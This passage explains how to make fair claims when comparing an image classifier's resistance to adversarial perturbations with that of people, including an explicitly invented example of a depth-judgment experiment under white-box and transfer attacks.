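The last item is the hardest to make fair, because researchers can't run a white-box attack on people. They can partly get around this by giving the classifier the harder test. If it makes fewer mistakes under a strong white-box attack than people make under a transfer attack, the difference in access can't explain why it did better. If it makes more mistakes, the result doesn't show which is harder to fool, because people might have made even more under a better attack.

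Here is an invented example of a claim that includes all seven details. Fifty people and one classifier judged which of two blocks was closer to the camera in 1,000 rendered scenes. Each person worked alone with no time limit. The correct answers came from the scene files, and any other answer counted as an error. Attackers could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. They used the classifier's own gradients to attack the classifier and the gradients of three other networks to attack people. The average person was wrong in 12 per cent of the scenes and the classifier in 4 per cent. These results would be good evidence that the classifier was harder to fool than the average person on this task, under those attacks.
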